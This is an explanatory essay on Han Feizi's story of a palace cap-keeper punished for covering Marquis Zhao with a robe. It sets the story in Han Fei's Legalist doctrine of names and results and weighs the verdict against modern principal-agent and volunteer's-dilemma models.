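# The Keeper of the Cap: Han Feizi's Story of a Servant Punished for Helping Outside His Office

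## What happens in the story, and where does it come from?

The keeper of the cap is a palace servant in a short story from chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese book of advice for rulers from the third century BCE. A ruler punishes him for doing another servant's job and punishes the other servant for neglecting it. The book is traditionally attributed to Han Fei, a prince of Han, a small state in central China unrelated to the later Han dynasty. Han Fei is the best-known writer of Legalism (the *fa* tradition), whose writers wanted government to rely on impersonal standards rather than on the virtue of officials.

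Marquis Zhao, the ruler of Han, gets drunk and falls asleep. His cap-keeper (*dianguan*) sees that he is cold and lays a robe over him. The marquis wakes, is pleased, and asks his attendants who covered him. When they tell him it was the cap-keeper, he punishes both the cap-keeper and the robe-keeper (*dianyi*). In Burton Watson's English translation of the chapter, *The Two Handles*, the robe-keeper's offence is "failing to do his duty" and the cap-keeper's is "overstepping his office". Han Fei adds that the marquis disliked the cold but thought it more dangerous for one official to trespass on the duties of another. The story takes fewer than ninety characters in Chinese.

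### Han Fei, Marquis Zhao and Shen Buhai

Most of what historians know about Han Fei comes from the *Shiji* (*Records of the Historian*), which Sima Qian wrote about a hundred years after Han Fei's death. According to its *Biographies of Laozi and Han Fei*, available on the Chinese Text Project, Han Fei stammered and could not argue aloud, but he wrote well. He studied under the philosopher Xunzi alongside Li Si, who later became chief minister of Qin, the powerful state to the west. As his own state weakened, Han Fei repeatedly wrote to its king with advice, which the king did not use. The king of Qin read two of Han Fei's essays and said he could die without regret if he met their author.

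They met when Qin attacked Han and the king of Han sent Han Fei to Qin as his envoy. Li Si and another courtier, Yao Jia, warned the king of Qin that a prince of Han would always work for Han. The king handed Han Fei over to the law officers, Li Si sent him poison, and the king's pardon arrived after Han Fei had died. Watson, in the introduction to his selected translation *Han Feizi* (2003), dates the death to 233 BCE and reports that scholars tentatively put the birth around 280.

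Han Fei may not have written all of the book that carries his name. Paul Goldin's *Introduction* to Han Fei and the *Han Feizi* distinguishes the man from the book and records that scholars have long doubted the authenticity of some parts. The first two chapters show why. In the first, in Project Gutenberg's Chinese text, *韩非子* (2007), a speaker offers the king of Qin a plan that includes the destruction of Han. The second opens with a plea to Qin to leave Han alone, then continues without a break into Li Si's rebuttal and a letter from Li Si to the king of Han. Han Fei can hardly have written the rebuttal or the letter. Chapter 7 has no such obvious sign of another author. Sima Qian does not mention it by title, but he names only a handful of essays from a body of writing that he puts at more than 100,000 characters, so the omission is weak evidence against Han Fei's authorship. By convention,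 readers call the author of any chapter Han Fei.

Marquis Zhao lived well before Han Fei. His chief minister, Shen Buhai, died in 337 BCE by Watson's dating, more than fifty years before Han Fei's probable birth. Han Fei was therefore retelling, or making up, a story about a past head of his own ruling house, and he begins it with the words "once in the past". The story is weak evidence for what happened in the marquis's bedchamber. Watson remarks that Han Fei usually cited history only to add to his catalogue of human folly, though here he presents the ruler as a model.

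Han Fei probably chose Marquis Zhao deliberately, because the marquis's minister, Shen Buhai, was one of the founders of the tradition in which Han Fei wrote. Sima Qian describes Shen as a former minor official of the state of Zheng who won office from Marquis Zhao through his learning. He ran the government of Han for fifteen years, and nobody invaded it while he lived. In chapter 43 of *Han Feizi 韓非子*, Han Fei gives the figure as seventeen years and complains that Han never rose to dominate the other states in that time. If Shen held office until his death, he started in about 352 BCE by the first figure and about 354 by the second.

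The summary of Shen's teaching in the same chapter is more relevant. Shen taught *shu*, the ruler's technique for managing officials. The ruler gives out offices according to ability, holds each man to what the title of his office requires, keeps the power of life and death for himself, and tests what his ministers can do. This summary already contains both of the main ideas of chapter 7. Watson traces the term for one of them, *xingming*, to the logicians of the period, but Sima Qian treats it as the core of Shen Buhai's doctrine. If Sima Qian is right, Marquis Zhao was the natural ruler to use in the example, since the leading teacher of the method served him.

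### The argument that leads up to the story

Han Fei opens chapter 7 with the two handles that give it its title, punishment and reward. By punishment he means mutilation and death, and by reward, honours and gifts. Ministers fear punishment and want rewards, so a ruler who keeps both in his own hands can control them.

The danger is that the ruler gives up control of punishment and reward. A scheming minister can take it without force, by talking the ruler into punishing the men the minister hates and rewarding the men he likes. Before long everyone in the state fears and courts the minister and ignores the ruler. Han Fei compares the ruler to a tiger, which overpowers a dog only because it has claws and teeth, and would lose if it gave them to the dog.

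Han Feizi then gives one case for each handle. Tian Chang, a minister in the state of Qi, asked his ruler for titles and stipends and passed them on to other ministers. He also used an oversized measure when he handed out grain to the common people. Duke Jian thus lost control of reward to Tian Chang, who assassinated him in 481 BCE. In the state of Song, a minister called Zihan told his ruler that since people love gifts and hate penalties, the ruler should give the gifts himself and leave the penalties to Zihan. The ruler agreed and came under Zihan's control. Watson notes that this second incident is otherwise unknown.

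Holding the handles is only half of the matter, because the ruler also has to know when to use which. For that Han Fei turns to *xingming*. Watson gives its literal sense as "forms and names" but translates it in this chapter as "names and results". The procedure goes as follows:

1. A minister comes forward with a proposal. These are his "words".
2. The ruler assigns him a task on the basis of those words.
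3. The ruler demands the accomplishment of that task, and looks at nothing else.
4. He then makes two comparisons: the accomplishment with the task, and the task with the words.
5. If both fit, he rewards the minister. If they do not, he punishes him.

Han Fei sets out the same steps in chapter 5, in almost the same words, so this was no passing thought.

Under the fifth step, the ruler punishes a minister who promises much and achieves little, as most masters would, but he also punishes one who promises little and achieves much. If a minister offers to bring in a thousand measures of grain and brings in two thousand, he has failed by Han Fei's rule, just as he would have with five hundred. Han Fei explains that in both cases the ruler is punishing the mismatch between promise and result, not the size of the result. The ruler is not displeased by the larger result, but he considers the mismatch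 so harmful that even a great accomplishment cannot make up for it.

The story of the cap-keeper comes directly after this, and its wording shows that it illustrates the same point. Han Fei writes that the ruler is not displeased with the overachieving minister's great accomplishments, but thinks the harm of the mismatch greater than the accomplishment. He writes that Marquis Zhao did dislike the cold, but thought the harm of trespassing on an office greater than the cold. In Chinese the two sentences have the same structure, including the phrase *hai shen yu* (害甚於), "the harm is greater than". The robe corresponds to the great accomplishment, since it is a real benefit that the ruler enjoys but that does not count in the servant's favour.

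The story does not fit exactly, because neither servant had proposed anything to the marquis, so there were no "words" to compare with the deed. Watson resolves this by explaining that Han Fei used "names" to mean a man's proposals and also the title and duties of his office. The cap-keeper's "name" is his post, which covers caps. On this reading, the servants represent the two ways a man can fail to match his office, since the robe-keeper did less than it required and the cap-keeper did more. In any case, Han Fei wanted offices to be exclusive, and in the next chapter he tells the ruler to appoint one man to each office and never let anyone hold two at once.

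### Did the cap-keeper die?

Translators differ on what happened to the cap-keeper. Watson has the marquis punish both men but doesn't specify how. In W. K. Liao's older translation, as Rasmusen and Zhao quote it, the marquis puts the cap-keeper to death.

The Chinese text on Project Gutenberg supports Watson's milder reading. In it, the marquis *jian zui* (兼罪), "punished together", the robe-keeper and the cap-keeper, so one verb covers both men. *Zui* means to find someone guilty or to punish him, without specifying the penalty. Han Fei then uses the same verb for each man separately when he gives the reasons. A killing would need a different word in the sentence about both men. Liao may have worked from an edition that had one, but this is unconfirmed. The Gutenberg wording is good evidence for the milder reading but not proof, because Project Gutenberg does not identify its edition and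 the text of this chapter sometimes needs correction. A few lines before the story, Watson replaces one character with another to get the sense "words and deeds".

The chapter does mention death just after the story, when Han Fei draws the lesson that an enlightened ruler does not let his ministers win merit by overstepping their offices, or say things that their actions do not bear out. Whoever oversteps his office dies (越官則死), and whoever fails to match his words is punished (不當則罪). The cap-keeper had overstepped his office, so a translator who read the story in light of this maxim would expect him to die.

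This leaves Watson's reading slightly awkward. In the maxim, *zui* is the lighter alternative to death, yet the story uses it for the marquis's punishment of the cap-keeper, whose offense is one for which Han Fei prescribes death. Perhaps Marquis Zhao was more lenient than the rule Han Fei drew from his example, or perhaps *zui* in the story is a general word that could include execution. Han Fei does not use his penalty words very strictly elsewhere. In the names-and-results passage of chapter 7, the minister whose results do not match receives *fa* (罰), an ordinary word for punishment. In the parallel passage of chapter 5, he receives *zhu* (誅), which can mean punishment or execution. None of these words is strong evidence on its own. It seems fairly secure that the marquis punished both servants, that the story in this wording does not specify how, and that Han Fei's general rule for overstepping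 office is death.

### What Han Fei leaves out

Han Fei does not state the cap-keeper's motive. He writes only that the cap-keeper saw that the ruler was cold and "therefore" put a robe on him. The cap-keeper may have acted from kindness, but he may equally have feared blame if the marquis fell ill, hoped for a reward, or wanted to show up the robe-keeper. Later in the chapter, Han Fei remarks that ministers serve their ruler in the hope of substantial gain and do not necessarily love him, but he does not apply this remark to the cap-keeper, and the verdict he reports does not depend on any motive.

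Han Fei says even less about the robe-keeper, recording only that the marquis thought he had failed in his duty. He could have been asleep, away on another errand, off duty, or standing in the same room doing nothing. These are very different degrees of fault, and a modern reader would want to know which it was before agreeing that he deserved punishment.

It is unclear whether the cap-keeper had any other way to get the marquis covered. When the marquis woke, attendants were close enough to answer him, and they knew who had brought the robe. So somebody was probably awake nearby while he slept and could have fetched the robe-keeper. But Han Fei does not mention how far away the robe-keeper was, how cold the night had become, or whether the cap-keeper tried to find him first. It is also unclear where the robe came from, and whether the cap-keeper had to go into the robe-keeper's stores to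 get it.

The marquis asks only one question, when he asks his attendants who covered him. There is no hearing, and neither of the two servants speaks in the story.

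## Why would Han Fei punish a helpful act?

Han Fei says that an official who takes on another's duties is a greater danger than the cold, but he does not say why. The rest of chapter 7 and other parts of the *Han Feizi* suggest four reasons: the ruler can no longer hold anyone to a task, officials can win power through kindness, servants learn to study their master's wishes, and officials who share work can form cliques.

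### Holding people to their tasks

The method of names and results, in which a ruler compares an official's deeds with his proposal or post, works only if the ruler sets the standard before he sees the result. Suppose the marquis had thanked the cap-keeper instead of punishing him. Any servant who neglected his own work could then point to something else useful he had done, and the marquis would have to decide each time whether it made up for the neglect. Han Fei did not want government to depend on such decisions. In chapter 40 he says he is writing for average rulers, who are neither sages nor monsters.

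In chapter 41, in the Chinese text on Project Gutenberg, Han Fei uses archery to show why a good result doesn't prove skill. If a man sharpens an arrow and shoots at random, the tip will always hit some tiny point, but nobody would call him a good archer, because he had no fixed target. Only a master can be sure of hitting a target five inches wide. Han Fei is criticizing clever talkers whom rulers admire for no practical reason, but the comparison also fits the cap-keeper. The marquis could not tell just from waking up warm whether his servant was good or had only been lucky.

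Chapter 34 tells a similar story about a husband and wife. Wu Qi, a general and reformer, showed his wife a woven band and asked her to make another like it. She made a much better one, and explained that she had used the same materials but taken more trouble. Wu Qi said that this was not what he had asked for and sent her back to her family. When her father pleaded for her, Wu Qi replied that there were no empty words in his house. In another version Han Fei records, Wu Qi sends her away because the band is too narrow. He punishes her for doing too much in one version and too little in the other, much as the marquis punished both the cap-keeper and the robe-keeper.

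Han Fei does not treat every surplus as an offence. In chapter 37, a governor dismisses a magistrate whose accounts show more revenue than his district's natural resources would explain. Han Fei, writing as an unnamed objector, says the governor talks like a man with no technique, since the extra money could have come from careful farming, thrift, trade or good weather. The magistrate's surplus seems acceptable because he had promised no particular figure and had raised the money in his own district. The cap-keeper had also promised nothing, but he had done another man's job.

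### Kindness as a route to power

Tian Chang, the minister with the oversized grain measure, won over the people of Qi by being generous. Watson's notes to *The Two Handles* add that he was said to have used the standard measure when he collected grain as tax. In chapter 35 Han Fei compares the people of Qi to horses that a famous charioteer had trained through thirst. The horses obeyed him until he drove them into a garden with a pond, where he could not hold them. Duke Jian taxed his people heavily and killed them freely, and Tian Chang's kindness drew them as the pond drew the horses. His kindness was dangerous because it really helped people, and they went over to him.

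This is a loose parallel to the cap-keeper, who was kind to the ruler rather than his subjects and would not have won followers by covering him with a robe. In a closer case, also in chapter 35, a king of Qin fell ill, and villagers bought oxen and prayed for his recovery. When a courtier congratulated him on this, the king fined each villager two suits of armour. He said they had prayed without orders because they loved him, and that if he returned their love he would have to bend the law to suit them, which would lead to ruin.

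Han Fei tells this story twice. In the other version the king has recovered, the people sacrifice oxen in thanks, and two courtiers tell him he has surpassed the sage kings of antiquity. The king fines the village heads and elders. The courtiers are too embarrassed to ask why until months later, when he is drinking and in a good mood. He answers that the people serve him because of his position, not because he loves them. If he gave up his position and relied on affection, they would stop serving him as soon as he failed to love them.

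The king's reasoning does apply to the robe. A ruler who accepts a favour owes something in return, and his gratitude may make it harder to punish the cap-keeper the next time the servant deserves it. A servant can create this danger without meaning any harm.

In *Submerged by Absolute Power*, the sinologist Yuri Pines (2013) finds Han Fei's preoccupation with usurpers odd, because they were rare in his lifetime. Subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), compared with more than fifty in the period before it. Tian Chang's coup was more than two centuries old when Han Fei used it as a warning. Pines suggests Han Fei was probably frightening rulers to win their trust, though he also wonders whether some plots failed and left no record. Either way, the risk from a single robe must have been tiny, and the argument is much stronger for ministers who hand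 out grain than for a servant like the keeper of the cap.

### Servants who study their master

In chapter 7 Han Fei also warns that courtiers will supply whatever the ruler is known to like. A king of Chu liked slim waists, so many people in his state starved themselves. Duke Huan of Qi, who ruled from 685 to 643 BCE, was fond of unusual food, so Yiya steamed his own son's head and served it to him. Yiya gained influence this way. When the duke died, the court was so busy fighting that nobody buried him until maggots crawled out of the room.

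The cap-keeper noticed a need the marquis had not expressed and met it. If the marquis rewards that, he teaches everyone in the palace to watch him for chances to win favor, and he cannot tell a servant who worries about his master's health from one who wants a promotion.

Yiya is an awkward example, though, because the dish fell within his office. In chapter 36 Han Fei describes him as the man in charge of the duke's flavours, so a rule against overstepping would not have stopped him. Guan Zhong, the duke's chief minister, advised the duke from his deathbed to dismiss Yiya and two other favourites, arguing that a man who does not love his own son cannot love his ruler. Han Fei rejects this advice because if the duke dismissed one such man, another would take his place. He thinks the duke should instead set rewards and punishments so that these men could do no harm. The worry about flattery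 is therefore a stronger reason not to reward unrequested favours than to keep caps and robes apart.

### Cliques

Han Fei ends his comment on the story by claiming that ministers who stick to their duties and speak honestly cannot band together for each other's benefit. He does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that officials who do each other's jobs can hide each other's failures. If the cap-keeper had fetched the robe every night and the attendants had kept quiet, the marquis would never have learned that his robe-keeper was neglecting his duty. When each task belongs to one man, the ruler knows whom to blame if it is not done.

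Han Fei writes in chapter 8 that ministers refrain from killing their ruler only because their cliques are not yet strong enough. But the cap-keeper does not look like a conspirator, since his act exposed the robe-keeper. By punishing them both, the marquis also gave them a shared reason to hide the next lapse. He learned the truth only because his attendants told him. Pines identifies this dependence as a general weakness in Han Fei's system, because the ruler needs reliable reports on his ministers and aides but has only ministers and aides to supply them.

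The argument about holding people to their tasks supports the verdict best of the four, because it applies even to an honest servant and a trivial favour.

### How far the rule goes

Han Fei also applied his view to Shun, a much grander helper than the cap-keeper. Chapter 36 tells a story about Shun before he became a sage king, when he was still a subject of the sage king Yao. Farmers were encroaching on each other's fields, so Shun went to farm among them, and within a year the boundaries were right. He did the same for fishermen who fought over the best spots and for potters who made shoddy pots. Confucius praises him, saying that none of this was part of Shun's office and that he did it to put right what had gone wrong.

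Han Fei asks why, if Yao was such a wise ruler, there was anything for Shun to put right. He adds that Shun corrected only one fault a year and could never have corrected them all in his lifetime, whereas Yao could have done it in ten days with rewards and punishments. Ten days is an exaggeration, but Han Fei is serious that a state that relies on good men stepping in will run out of them.

The harshest parallel is in the *Guanzi*, a collection that bears Guan Zhong's name, although its essays date from the fourth to second centuries BCE. As Pines explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, chapter 45 advises the ruler to execute a minister for any unauthorised action, even a successful one, and to pardon a minister who fails while strictly following orders. Han Fei offers no such pardon in chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi*, where the ruler punishes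 a minister who falls short of his own proposal. The difference makes some sense, because Han Fei's minister chose his own target, while the minister in the *Guanzi* was following orders. The robe-keeper would have had no excuse under either rule unless someone had ordered him to stay away.

### Could the cap-keeper have said something?

Han Fei's most useful statement about what an official may do outside his post is in chapter 43. The chapter opens with the question of whether a state more urgently needs the teaching of Han Fei's predecessor Shen Buhai, who was Marquis Zhao's minister, or that of another predecessor, Shang Yang, who reformed the laws of Qin. Han Fei replies that a state needs both, just as a man needs both food and winter clothes to survive. Shen had a technique for managing officials but no consistent law. The state of Han had split off from Jin and kept Jin's laws alongside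 its own, so dishonest officials followed whichever suited them. Shang Yang had law but lacked a technique for managing officials, and Qin's ministers took the profits of its victories for themselves.

Han Fei thinks a ruler cannot simply combine the teachings of Shang Yang and Shen Buhai, because each was incomplete even on its own subject. Shang Yang gave soldiers government posts for cutting off enemy heads, which Han Fei compares to making them doctors and carpenters on the same basis. Shen Buhai said that officials should not go beyond their office, or speak even of what they know. Han Fei accepts the first rule, which he calls keeping to one's post, but rejects the second because it leaves faults unreported. A ruler depends on the eyes and ears of the whole state, so he needs people to tell him what they know.

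The cap-keeper was not free to pick up the robe. Han Fei never says what he could have done instead, so any answer is an inference. After the marquis woke, the cap-keeper could have told him about the robe-keeper's neglect. He could probably have roused the robe-keeper or sent an attendant for him, although chapter 43 is about informing the ruler, not prompting a colleague. Perhaps he could also have woken the marquis, at some risk to himself.

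The keeper of the cap may even have had a duty to report the neglect. In chapter 38, a duke asks the philosopher Zisi about a man reputed to be a bad son, and Zisi replies that he does not concern himself with people's faults. Another courtier lists three of the man's faults. The duke thinks better of Zisi for not answering, but Han Fei thinks he should have favored the courtier, because people who report wrongdoing deserve reward and those who don't deserve punishment.

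Later in the same chapter, however, Han Fei quotes Shen's maxim with approval, including the ban on speaking. A court musician had lectured a king of Qin on strategy, and Han Fei objects that the musician's job was to keep the strings in tune. The passages are hard to reconcile completely. Han Fei adds that the musician did not know what he was talking about, so Han Fei may have meant that servants should report what they have seen and keep quiet about what they do not understand. On that reading, the cap-keeper could speak, because he needed no expertise to see that the ruler was cold.

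### Bids, armies and a simple computer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Goldin compares managing people by names and results to a call for bids, in which a minister makes an offer and the ruler holds him to it. The comparison fits the minister who promises a thousand measures of grain better than it fits the cap-keeper.

In discussing the *Guanzi*, Pines draws a comparison with an army. A junior officer may be cleverer than his commander, but he must still obey, because preserving the chain of command matters more than having the best person at the top. Each commander also has sole authority over his own unit, much as the robe-keeper has sole charge of the robes. Pines adds that the Warring States blurred the line between civilian and military life, so the comparison would have seemed less strange then than now. It is imperfect, though, because the cap-keeper disobeyed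 no order, and servants in a bedroom can improvise more safely than soldiers in battle.

In *Disputers of the Tao* (1989), A. C. Graham wrote that Han Fei's ruler "has no functions which could not be performed by an elementary computer". The ministers have the ideas and do the work, and the ruler checks results against names. Marquis Zhao does roughly this just after waking from a drunken sleep. He finds out who acted, compares the act with the man's post and punishes the mismatch. Han Fei saw the simplicity of the ruler's job as an advantage, since a hereditary throne often goes to somebody with no talent for judging people.

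Sima Tan, an early critic of the Legalists and the father of the historian Sima Qian, praised them for separating offices so clearly that nobody could overstep their own. But he also called them strict and unkind, and thought their approach could work once but not permanently.

### The marquis's smile

The marquis himself breaks one of Han Fei's rules by letting his attendants see that he is pleased to wake up under a robe. A few lines later, Han Fei warns that a ruler who shows his likes gives his ministers a clue about how to behave. In chapter 8 he adds that if a ruler shows delight, his affairs will multiply.

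A Legalist could reply that the marquis's show of pleasure gave courtiers a clue to his tastes, but the punishment made it useless. Courtiers study a ruler's tastes because they expect to benefit, and the marquis has just shown that they won't benefit from pleasing him outside their office. His good mood may also have helped him get an honest answer, since the attendants might have protected the cap-keeper from an angry master. Han Fei does recommend such tricks elsewhere, including saying the opposite of what one means. But he gives no hint that the marquis was pretending, and the simpler reading is that the marquis made a mistake by showing his pleasure and then judged correctly.

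### What happens in an emergency?

Rigidity is a more serious problem. Jackson Smith (2024), in *Legalism Reconsidered*, a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that a Legalist state needs a large and slow bureaucracy to limit the damage a terrible ruler can do, but that this slowness leaves it helpless in a crisis. He uses the cap-keeper to show that even an exceptional official would not step outside his post to save the situation, because the penalty is too severe to risk. He grants that the ban is reasonable in the abstract, since ambitious officials would use any exception to gather power. For the same reason, he does not think that special emergency powers, like those of a Roman dictator, would solve the problem.

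Parts of this argument are shaky. Han Fei says little about bureaucracy, and Smith takes most of his account of it from the sociologist Max Weber and the history of Qin. Smith's estimate that Legalism would fail about once a century counts seven admired kings as failures alongside two tyrants. But the point about the cap-keeper doesn't depend on either claim, because if a ruler kills people for taking initiative, others will stop taking it, even in a small palace.

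The best Legalist reply is that a crisis calls for orders more than for volunteers. In chapter 35, Han Fei observes that an official who runs to a fire with a jar of water does the work of one man, while an official who directs the others commands ten thousand. Combined with the duty to speak in chapter 43, this gives a workable procedure in which whoever sees the danger reports it and the ruler orders the nearest people to act. Smith's main example, the Chinese famine of 1958–61, fits this reply quite well because it involved a failure to report, which Han Fei condemns. Smith writes that reports from the countryside came late and were often deliberately false, and that the central government did not address the problem until millions had died.

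The reply works only if the ruler is awake, there is time to ask him, and he says yes. In another story from chapter 35, a minister asks a king of Qin to open the royal parks during a famine so that the people can eat the acorns, dates and chestnuts. The king refuses because this would feed both those who had earned a reward and those who had not. In one version he adds that it is better to die in good order than to live in disorder. Han Fei presents him as a king who understood his position.

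## Is the verdict sound as a rule for delegating work?

Economists would call the marquis's difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, a paper on the goals of AI systems, summarise the standard account. The two parties want different things, and the principal cannot easily see whether the agent has served her interests or abused the discretion she gave him. They add that economists tend to understate how much the agent needs that discretion. People delegate because the agent is more capable, knows more or has more time, and an agent who is not allowed to use these advantages is not much help. The marquis's servants, for example, knew that he was cold while he was asleep and unaware of it.

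Several modern readers have found this problem in Han Fei. The political scientist Peter Moody calls it "principal-agency" in an online essay, *Han Feizi on How to Get Your Way*. The ruler makes the laws but depends on ministers to enforce them, so his main job is to hold the ministers to account. *Rational Choice Analysis in Classical Chinese Political Thought* (2008) extends the approach to despotism in general, against critics who think it suits only the modern West.

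Choi (1989), in *Political economy of Han Feitzu*, finds in Han Fei something close to the "economic man" of modern theory. Han Fei's ministers are calculating people who will use their posts to enrich themselves unless the law stops them. But Han Fei thought self-interest could also be useful. In a passage that Choi quotes, a master feeds and pays a farmhand well to get deeper ploughing, and the farmhand works hard to get good soup and money, though neither loves the other. The farmhand's extra effort is welcome, presumably because it stays in the field he was hired to plough. Choi does not discuss the cap-keeper and leaves the enforcement of the law to a later paper, so his article supports Han Fei's view of ministers more than any particular punishment.

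Rasmusen and Zhao (2015) tell the story in *Niccolò Machiavelli*, a draft comparing Machiavelli with Han Fei. They use it to show that Han Fei takes rule-following to an extreme, punishing people for doing more than they were told as well as for disobeying. They do not put this in principal–agent terms, although they remark elsewhere that "incentives" describes Legalism better than "laws".

Han Fei saw the problem clearly, but Moody points to a weakness in his solution. The system fails if anyone can manipulate the ruler, yet the ruler has desires too, and Han Fei advises good officials to play on them to get a hearing. Marquis Zhao has to punish a man who has just pleased him, which many of the average rulers Han Fei was writing for would not manage to do.

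### When is uninvited help worth allowing?

A small calculation helps here. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose uninvited help is worth *b* to the ruler when the helper is harmless, and costs him *c* when the helper abuses the access it gives him. The ruler cannot tell which kind of helper he faces. If a share *p* of helpers is harmless, allowing help gains him on average

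*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 200, the ruler should allow help only if more than about 99.5% of helpers are harmless, so one traitor among 200 servants is enough to justify a ban. With *c* = 5, the threshold falls to about 83%, and the ruler can tolerate one bad servant in seven. Whether the verdict is wise in a given palace therefore depends on how much harm an abuser could do there.

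The high figure suits a minister like Tian Chang, whose generosity with grain helped him usurp power. The robe is a less clear case, but I would put it nearer to the low figure, unless rewarding the keeper of the cap would encourage others to try something more dangerous. Anyone who leans over a drunk, sleeping ruler could kill him, but *c* should include only the danger added by letting the keeper carry a robe as well. That is small, because he presumably gets close to the ruler's head already.

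A ban also does less harm when there is another way to get the job done. Suppose the cap-keeper could have fetched the robe-keeper, and the short delay would have lost only a fifth of the benefit. The ruler then loses 0.2 instead of 1 by banning direct help, and with *c* = 5 the threshold rises from 83% to about 96%. Han Fei's rule is easier to defend if servants may speak up, as chapter 43 suggests they may.

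The calculation does not determine how severe the punishment should be. If a ban is worthwhile, the penalty has to outweigh what a helper hopes to gain, which for a cap-keeper is probably not much. A death penalty would also frighten servants away from things they are allowed to do, since few people will risk their lives on a guess about what their office covers.

The ruler also doesn't have to apply one rule to everything. He could allow any servant to cover him when he is cold, but only one to open the granary. A short list of permitted acts, fixed in advance, takes no more judgement to apply than the rule about caps and robes. It would therefore meet the objection a Legalist might raise, that exceptions call for judgement which average rulers lack.

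### Jobs that are hard to measure

Employers can have good reason to restrict outside activities even if none of their workers is dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who divides his attention between his employer's task and private business. The employer can pay him by results, but she measures the results with some error, so his pay depends partly on luck. He dislikes risk and she has to compensate him for it. The worse the measurement, the less she should pay by results. In their model the best rate is

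α = *p* / (1 + *r*σ² / (d*t*/dα)).

Here *p* is the value to the employer of a unit of the agent's attention (no longer the share of harmless helpers), *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and d*t*/dα is how strongly his effort on the main task responds to pay. When σ² rises, α falls, so the agent has less reason to attend to the main task and private business becomes more tempting. The employer's remedy is to forbid it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she can ban an activity but cannot ration it, much as it is easier for an office to forbid personal calls than to limit them to 2% of working hours.

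Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour on the main task is worth 1 to the employer, and *t* hours on a private errand are worth √*t* to her agent. If she pays him 0.8 for each hour's worth of measured work, he spends about 0.4 hours on the errand. He gains about 0.6 from it and she loses about 0.4, so she should allow the errand and pay him a lower fixed wage in return. If she pays only 0.25, he spends four hours on the errand. He then gains 2 and she loses 4, so she should forbid it because he gives it too much time, even though the errand itself is as valuable as before.

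Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a salesperson on commission should have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, and that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

The cap-keeper looks more like the bureaucrat. Guarding a cap produces no output to measure, and a sleeping master cannot watch him do it. If he could win favor by attending to the marquis's comfort, he might start to watch the marquis and neglect the cap. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that bureaucracies try to limit "influence activities", meaning efforts to sway one's superiors. Han Fei had a similar worry about servants who study their master.

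Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also fits the story poorly because they assume that outside activities benefit only the agent. They say that such activities could benefit the principal too, but that allowing for this would complicate the mathematics. The robe did benefit the principal, and laying it over him took a minute or so, during which the cap was probably safe. Their argument supports a ban on covering him only if the cap-keeper was seeking favor, and Han Fei does not say that he was.

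Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations*, comes closer to the story by modelling agents who can put effort into each other's tasks. In this model, the principal sometimes does best with a strict division of labour and sometimes with teamwork, but never with agents who specialise and help each other a little. This gives the marquis some support, since occasional favours between servants may be worse than either extreme. But it does not show which extreme he should choose, and teamwork seems at least as sensible as strict division for two men with simple jobs in the same bedroom.

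Historical evidence also counts against strict bans. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, examine the English East India Company, whose employees in Asia were more than seven months away by sea. The Company paid them low, flat wages and could not monitor them closely. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, it should have banned private trade, but it allowed and even encouraged it. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu explain that employees had a strong reason to do the Company's work properly because dismissal would have cost them much of their private income.

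Outside activity can therefore strengthen an agent's incentives if he may continue it only while he does his main job well. The marquis could have accepted favours only from servants whose own work was in order. Under that rule, he would still have punished the robe-keeper but, as far as anyone knows, not the cap-keeper.

### Why punish the robe-keeper as well?

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, in their model, two agents should never share responsibility for the same task. An agent whose pay depends on a task bears some of the risk in measuring it, so an employer who makes two agents responsible has to compensate both for that risk. The result assumes identical agents and small tasks, but it is consistent with Han Fei's advice to appoint one man to each office.

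The volunteer's dilemma gives a simpler reason. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which one person's effort is enough to help everyone, so each player hopes somebody else will act. He connects this with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders.

Suppose that either servant may cover the marquis. Each gains 1 if somebody does, perhaps because both will suffer if the marquis wakes up cold and angry. A servant who gets up to do it loses 0.25, so he is sure of 0.75. A servant who waits gets 1 if the other acts and nothing if he doesn't, so waiting is equally good when the other acts with probability 0.75. In the symmetric equilibrium, each servant therefore holds back with probability 0.25. Neither acts on one night in sixteen (0.25 × 0.25), and both get up on nine nights in sixteen (0.75 × 0.75).

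In theory, the marquis is more likely to stay cold when he has more servants. With three, each holds back half the time and he stays cold one night in eight. With five, he stays cold more than one night in six. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups but typically do not find that larger groups fail more often.

Naming one owner removes his reason to wait for someone else. If the robe-keeper knows that nobody else will act, he gets 0.75 by acting and nothing by waiting, so he gets up. Punishing him when he fails strengthens that incentive. The marquis punishes him even though the robe arrived, which matters because he could otherwise sleep through every night when a colleague was likely to step in.

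But a single owner has no backup. If the robe-keeper is ill or asleep more than one night in sixteen, then on these numbers the marquis would be cold less often with both servants responsible for the job. He would do better still with an owner and a backup. Suppose the robe-keeper fails on one night in ten, and the cap-keeper notices and steps in on three of every four such nights. The marquis is then cold on only one night in forty.

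Having a backup need not make the servant responsible for a task lazy, as long as the marquis punishes that servant every time the backup has to act. The volunteer's dilemma therefore supports punishing the robe-keeper, at least if he had no excuse, but gives little reason to punish the cap-keeper. The case against the cap-keeper has to rest on the danger of giving him access or on his pursuit of favor.

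Diekmann also finds that the game has a definitive solution only if the players can communicate freely. Two servants in the same room could whisper to each other and agree on who should act.

### What would the law say?

Modern law is more lenient toward people who act without express authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act. The cap-keeper could have argued that any master wants to be kept warm, and the marquis could have replied that he had appointed someone else to do it. After the punishment, no servant could reasonably share the cap-keeper's belief, but the cap-keeper had no such clear notice before he acted.

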